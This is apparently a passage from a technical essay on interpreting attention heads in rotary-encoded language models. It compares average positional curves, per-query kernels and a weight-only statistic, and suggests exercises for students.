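This test is a weak check of the properties that matter most for a previous-token head. It leaves out offset 0, so it can't show whether a curve separates the previous token from the current one. Correlation also doesn't depend on the height of the peak, so a curve half as tall as the real one would correlate perfectly with it but predict much flatter attention.

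The averages are also unreliable at offset 0. If tokens are random and independent, the mean first-layer score at any offset of 1 or more is exactly the value on the curve. At offset 0, the query and key come from the same token, so their token-specific parts are related, and the curve omits their contribution to the mean score. For a head that uses content to lower the current token's score, as some heads in GPT-2 small do, the curve would be wrong at the offset that competes most with the previous token. The curve also uses the same key for BOS as for every other token, so it misses attention to BOS.

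The choice of text for the averages seems to matter less. When *TriAttention* computed them from chat, code or the HTML of Google's homepage, accuracy on a mathematics exam stayed between 43.3 and 46.7 percent. This is only indirect evidence about the curves, because the exam tests the whole memory-saving method.

### Sizes by frequency

A second substitute compares query and key lengths in each rotary pair, as Barbero and colleagues did for Gemma. *TriAttention* multiplies the average query length by the average key length in each pair and plots the two pairs with the largest products. This assumes that a pair that can add a lot to a score also strongly influences where the head attends.

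The softmax can cancel most of what a slow pair with large lengths adds, depending on the angle between query and key. Suppose a slow pair turns by 0.01 radians per token and the product of its query and key lengths is 1,000, while a fast pair turns by 1 radian per token and the product is 1. If both peak at offset 1, the slow pair raises the previous token's score 0.05 above its neighbours', and the fast pair raises it 0.46 above. But if the slow pair is a quarter turn away from its peak, its contribution changes by about 10 from each offset to the next, which outweighs the fast pair's contribution. The lengths are the same in both cases, so they are useful for choosing which pairs to inspect, but identifying the offset a head prefers also requires the angles.

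### Kernels for one query and one key

Averages become unnecessary if the student fixes a particular query and key. *Positional Kernels of Attention Heads* starts from models such as GPT-2, where it splits each key into a fixed positional part and a content part. The positional kernel is the softmax of the scores that a query gives to the positional parts alone. For rotary models the post suggests a kernel that depends on both a query and a key, which in the notation used here is

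$$\kappa_\Delta(q, k) = \frac{e^{\,q R^\Delta k^T / \sqrt{d_{head}}}}{\sum_{\Delta'} e^{\,q R^{\Delta'} k^T / \sqrt{d_{head}}}}$$

This kernel is how the query would distribute its attention if every visible token had the key $k$. The code above computes it if `Q.mean(0)` and `K.mean(0)` are replaced with single rows. The three columns of percentages in the example are kernels for three different queries and the same key.

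In the first layer, the student can check a kernel exactly by running the model on a text that repeats one token, with no BOS. Every position then has the same unrotated query and key, so the model's attention pattern has to match the kernel. The same test was only approximate in the ARENA model.

The average curve is safe to use if the kernels for many tokens nearly coincide. The post reports that kernels often depend only weakly on the key, but gives no figures for rotary models. However, the key matters for Gemma's apostrophe head, whose kernel for an apostrophe key peaks at offset 1. An average over the vocabulary would hide that peak because it includes thousands of other tokens.

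The post also reduces each kernel to an effective token count, $1/\sum_\Delta \kappa_\Delta^2$, which equals $n$ for a head that attends evenly to $n$ tokens. In the example it is 1.3 for both $t = 0$ and $t = 1$, although one query attends to the previous token and the other to the token before that. The count measures only how sharp a head is, so it has to be read together with the position of the peak.

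### Statistics from the weights alone

Computing kernels and average curves requires token vectors. In *Notes on rotary positional embeddings (RoPE)*, Wendler (2025) suggests finding positional heads without them, by searching trained models for heads whose matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ have rank 1. If one coordinate of the residual stream is the same for every token, a head can use such matrices to build its shared query and key from that coordinate alone. Wendler lists this search as an idea and reports no results.

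Measurements by Cheng and colleagues, who counted how many directions a matrix needs to account for 95 percent of its squared size, suggest that the search would miss most of these heads. In heads that attend at a small fixed offset, the queries and keys needed few directions, but $W_Q$ and $W_K$ needed many more, so the weights alone don't reveal the shared query and key.

Bento asks a more modest question, which is how much rotation can change a head's scores at all. The statistic compares the change in the QK matrix at offset $\Delta$ with the unrotated matrix:

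$$\rho = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{\Delta \in D} \frac{\lVert W_Q (R^\Delta - I) W_K^T \rVert_F^2}{\lVert W_Q W_K^T \rVert_F^2}, \qquad D = \{1, 2, 4, 8, \dots\}$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries, and the offsets run up to the context length. The statistic $\rho$ is an invariant because it depends only on the products $M_\Delta$. Rotating $W_Q$ and $W_K$ together within a pair, or scaling one up and the other down by the same factor, changes neither the head's scores nor $\rho$.

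For a head with a single pair, whose two columns in $W_Q$ are orthogonal and equally long, each term is $2 - 2\cos(g\Delta)$. The average over the sampled offsets, which run from 1 to 2,048, is 2.03 for a pair that turns by 1 radian per token and 0.005 for one that turns by 1/10,000 of a radian. If $\rho$ is zero, position has no effect on the scores at any of the sampled offsets, for any input.

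Bento computed $\rho$ for every head in four models and compared it with each head's induction score on repeated random tokens:

| Model | Rank correlation with induction score | Ten strongest induction heads lie in the |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | −0.74 | lowest 14% of $\rho$ |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | −0.71 | lowest 7% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | −0.55 | lowest 17% |
| Mistral-7B | −0.59 | lowest 30% |

The correlations are strong for a number computed without any text, but many heads with a low $\rho$ are not induction heads.

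Bento did not test previous-token heads, and $\rho$ can't identify them. In the single-pair example, turning the key by a fixed angle moves the peak from offset 1 to any other offset but leaves $\rho$ at 2.03. A high $\rho$ means that a head could respond to position, but Bento stresses that the head may still ignore position on a given input. A previous-token head can also have a low $\rho$. If slow pairs add a large constant to all its scores, the constant cancels in the softmax but enlarges the denominator of $\rho$. Bento acknowledges this sensitivity and expects weight decay, which penalises large weights during training, to limit it.

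The statistic $\rho$ also ignores biases, which all four models lack. In Qwen2.5, the shared key of some first-layer heads comes almost entirely from the bias, so $\rho$ would leave out what makes those heads positional.

As a practical test, Bento applied YaRN to Mistral-7B. YaRN rescales the rotation speeds so that a model can accept longer texts. Rescaling every head raised perplexity on short texts from 7.63 to 19.37, and rescaling only the half with the highest $\rho$ raised it to 12.92. Rescaling any half of the heads might well do less damage than rescaling all of them, and Bento reports no comparison with a random half.

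### Which circuit calculations still work

Rotary encoding doesn't change the value side of the head. *RoVE* (García-Castellanos, Weiler and Bekkers, 2026) writes out the circuits of a one-layer attention-only model and shows that each head still has one fixed matrix $W_V W_O$ for what it copies. A student can therefore study what a previous-token head moves in the same way as in the ARENA model.

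The sum over sources from the ARENA exercise survives too, because rotation is linear. Only the matrix in the middle of each table changes. For an induction head that reads from a perfect previous-token head, the matching part of the score becomes

$$x_i\; W_Q' R^{\,i-j}\, W_K'^T\, (W_V W_O)^T\, x_{j-1}^T$$

The prediction that a token should match itself now has to hold at every offset. If the induction head relies on slow pairs, as Bento's results suggest, the table changes little over short distances, and checking a few offsets may be enough.

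Position is also harder to find in the residual stream of a rotary model. Gu and colleagues removed the positional vectors from the activations of a model with absolute embeddings, and this reduced accuracy more than removing random vectors of the same length. In a model with both absolute and rotary encoding, that difference disappeared after the second layer. They conclude that rotary encoding moves positional information into the query and key weights. A purely rotary model has no positional vectors to remove, so the test used a hybrid and gives only indirect evidence about ordinary rotary models.

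In DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention, a newer design, each head adds an unrotated score to a rotated one. Position enters only through the rotated score, so the unrotated part has a single QK matrix that can be read in the usual way. RoVE, another newer design, rotates the values as well as the queries and keys, which replaces $W_V W_O$ with a different matrix for each offset, $W_V R^{-\Delta} W_O$. García-Castellanos and colleagues note that DeepSeek-V4 uses the same operation for different reasons. In their 354-million-parameter model, rotating the values lowered perplexity from 15.64 to 15.52 at the training length and by much more on longer texts, so other developers may adopt it. A sharp previous-token head would be only slightly harder to read, because only the matrix for offset 1 matters.

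### Which kind of model to teach with

In a shortformer-style model, each head has one positional table, which the student can check exactly against the running model. The student can learn about masks, softmax and controls without having to define an average token.

A rotary model is worth studying because *TriAttention* describes rotary encoding as the dominant scheme in modern language models, while shortformer-style embeddings are used mainly in research and teaching. Students who have seen only the ARENA model may expect every head to have a positional term separable from content. A rotary head is also simpler to plot, because it needs a curve with 2,048 points instead of a table with 4.2 million entries.

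Gu and colleagues found another possible advantage when they trained six-layer models to report the distance between two marked words. In the rotary model, one first-layer head did nearly all the positional processing. Removing that head cut accuracy by about 60 percent, while removing any other had little effect. A head like that would be easy for students to find, but positional processing wasn't concentrated in one head when the same architecture learned to count words, so a language model may not have one.

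The shortformer-style model is the better place to start, since a beginner needs an answer that is either right or wrong. A rotary exercise could follow. The student would pick a first-layer head with a high previous-token score, run the model on several texts, each a different token repeated, and plot the kernels on the same axes. If they all peak at offset 1, the average curve is a fair description of the head. If they don't, the student has found tokens whose content changes where the head attends.
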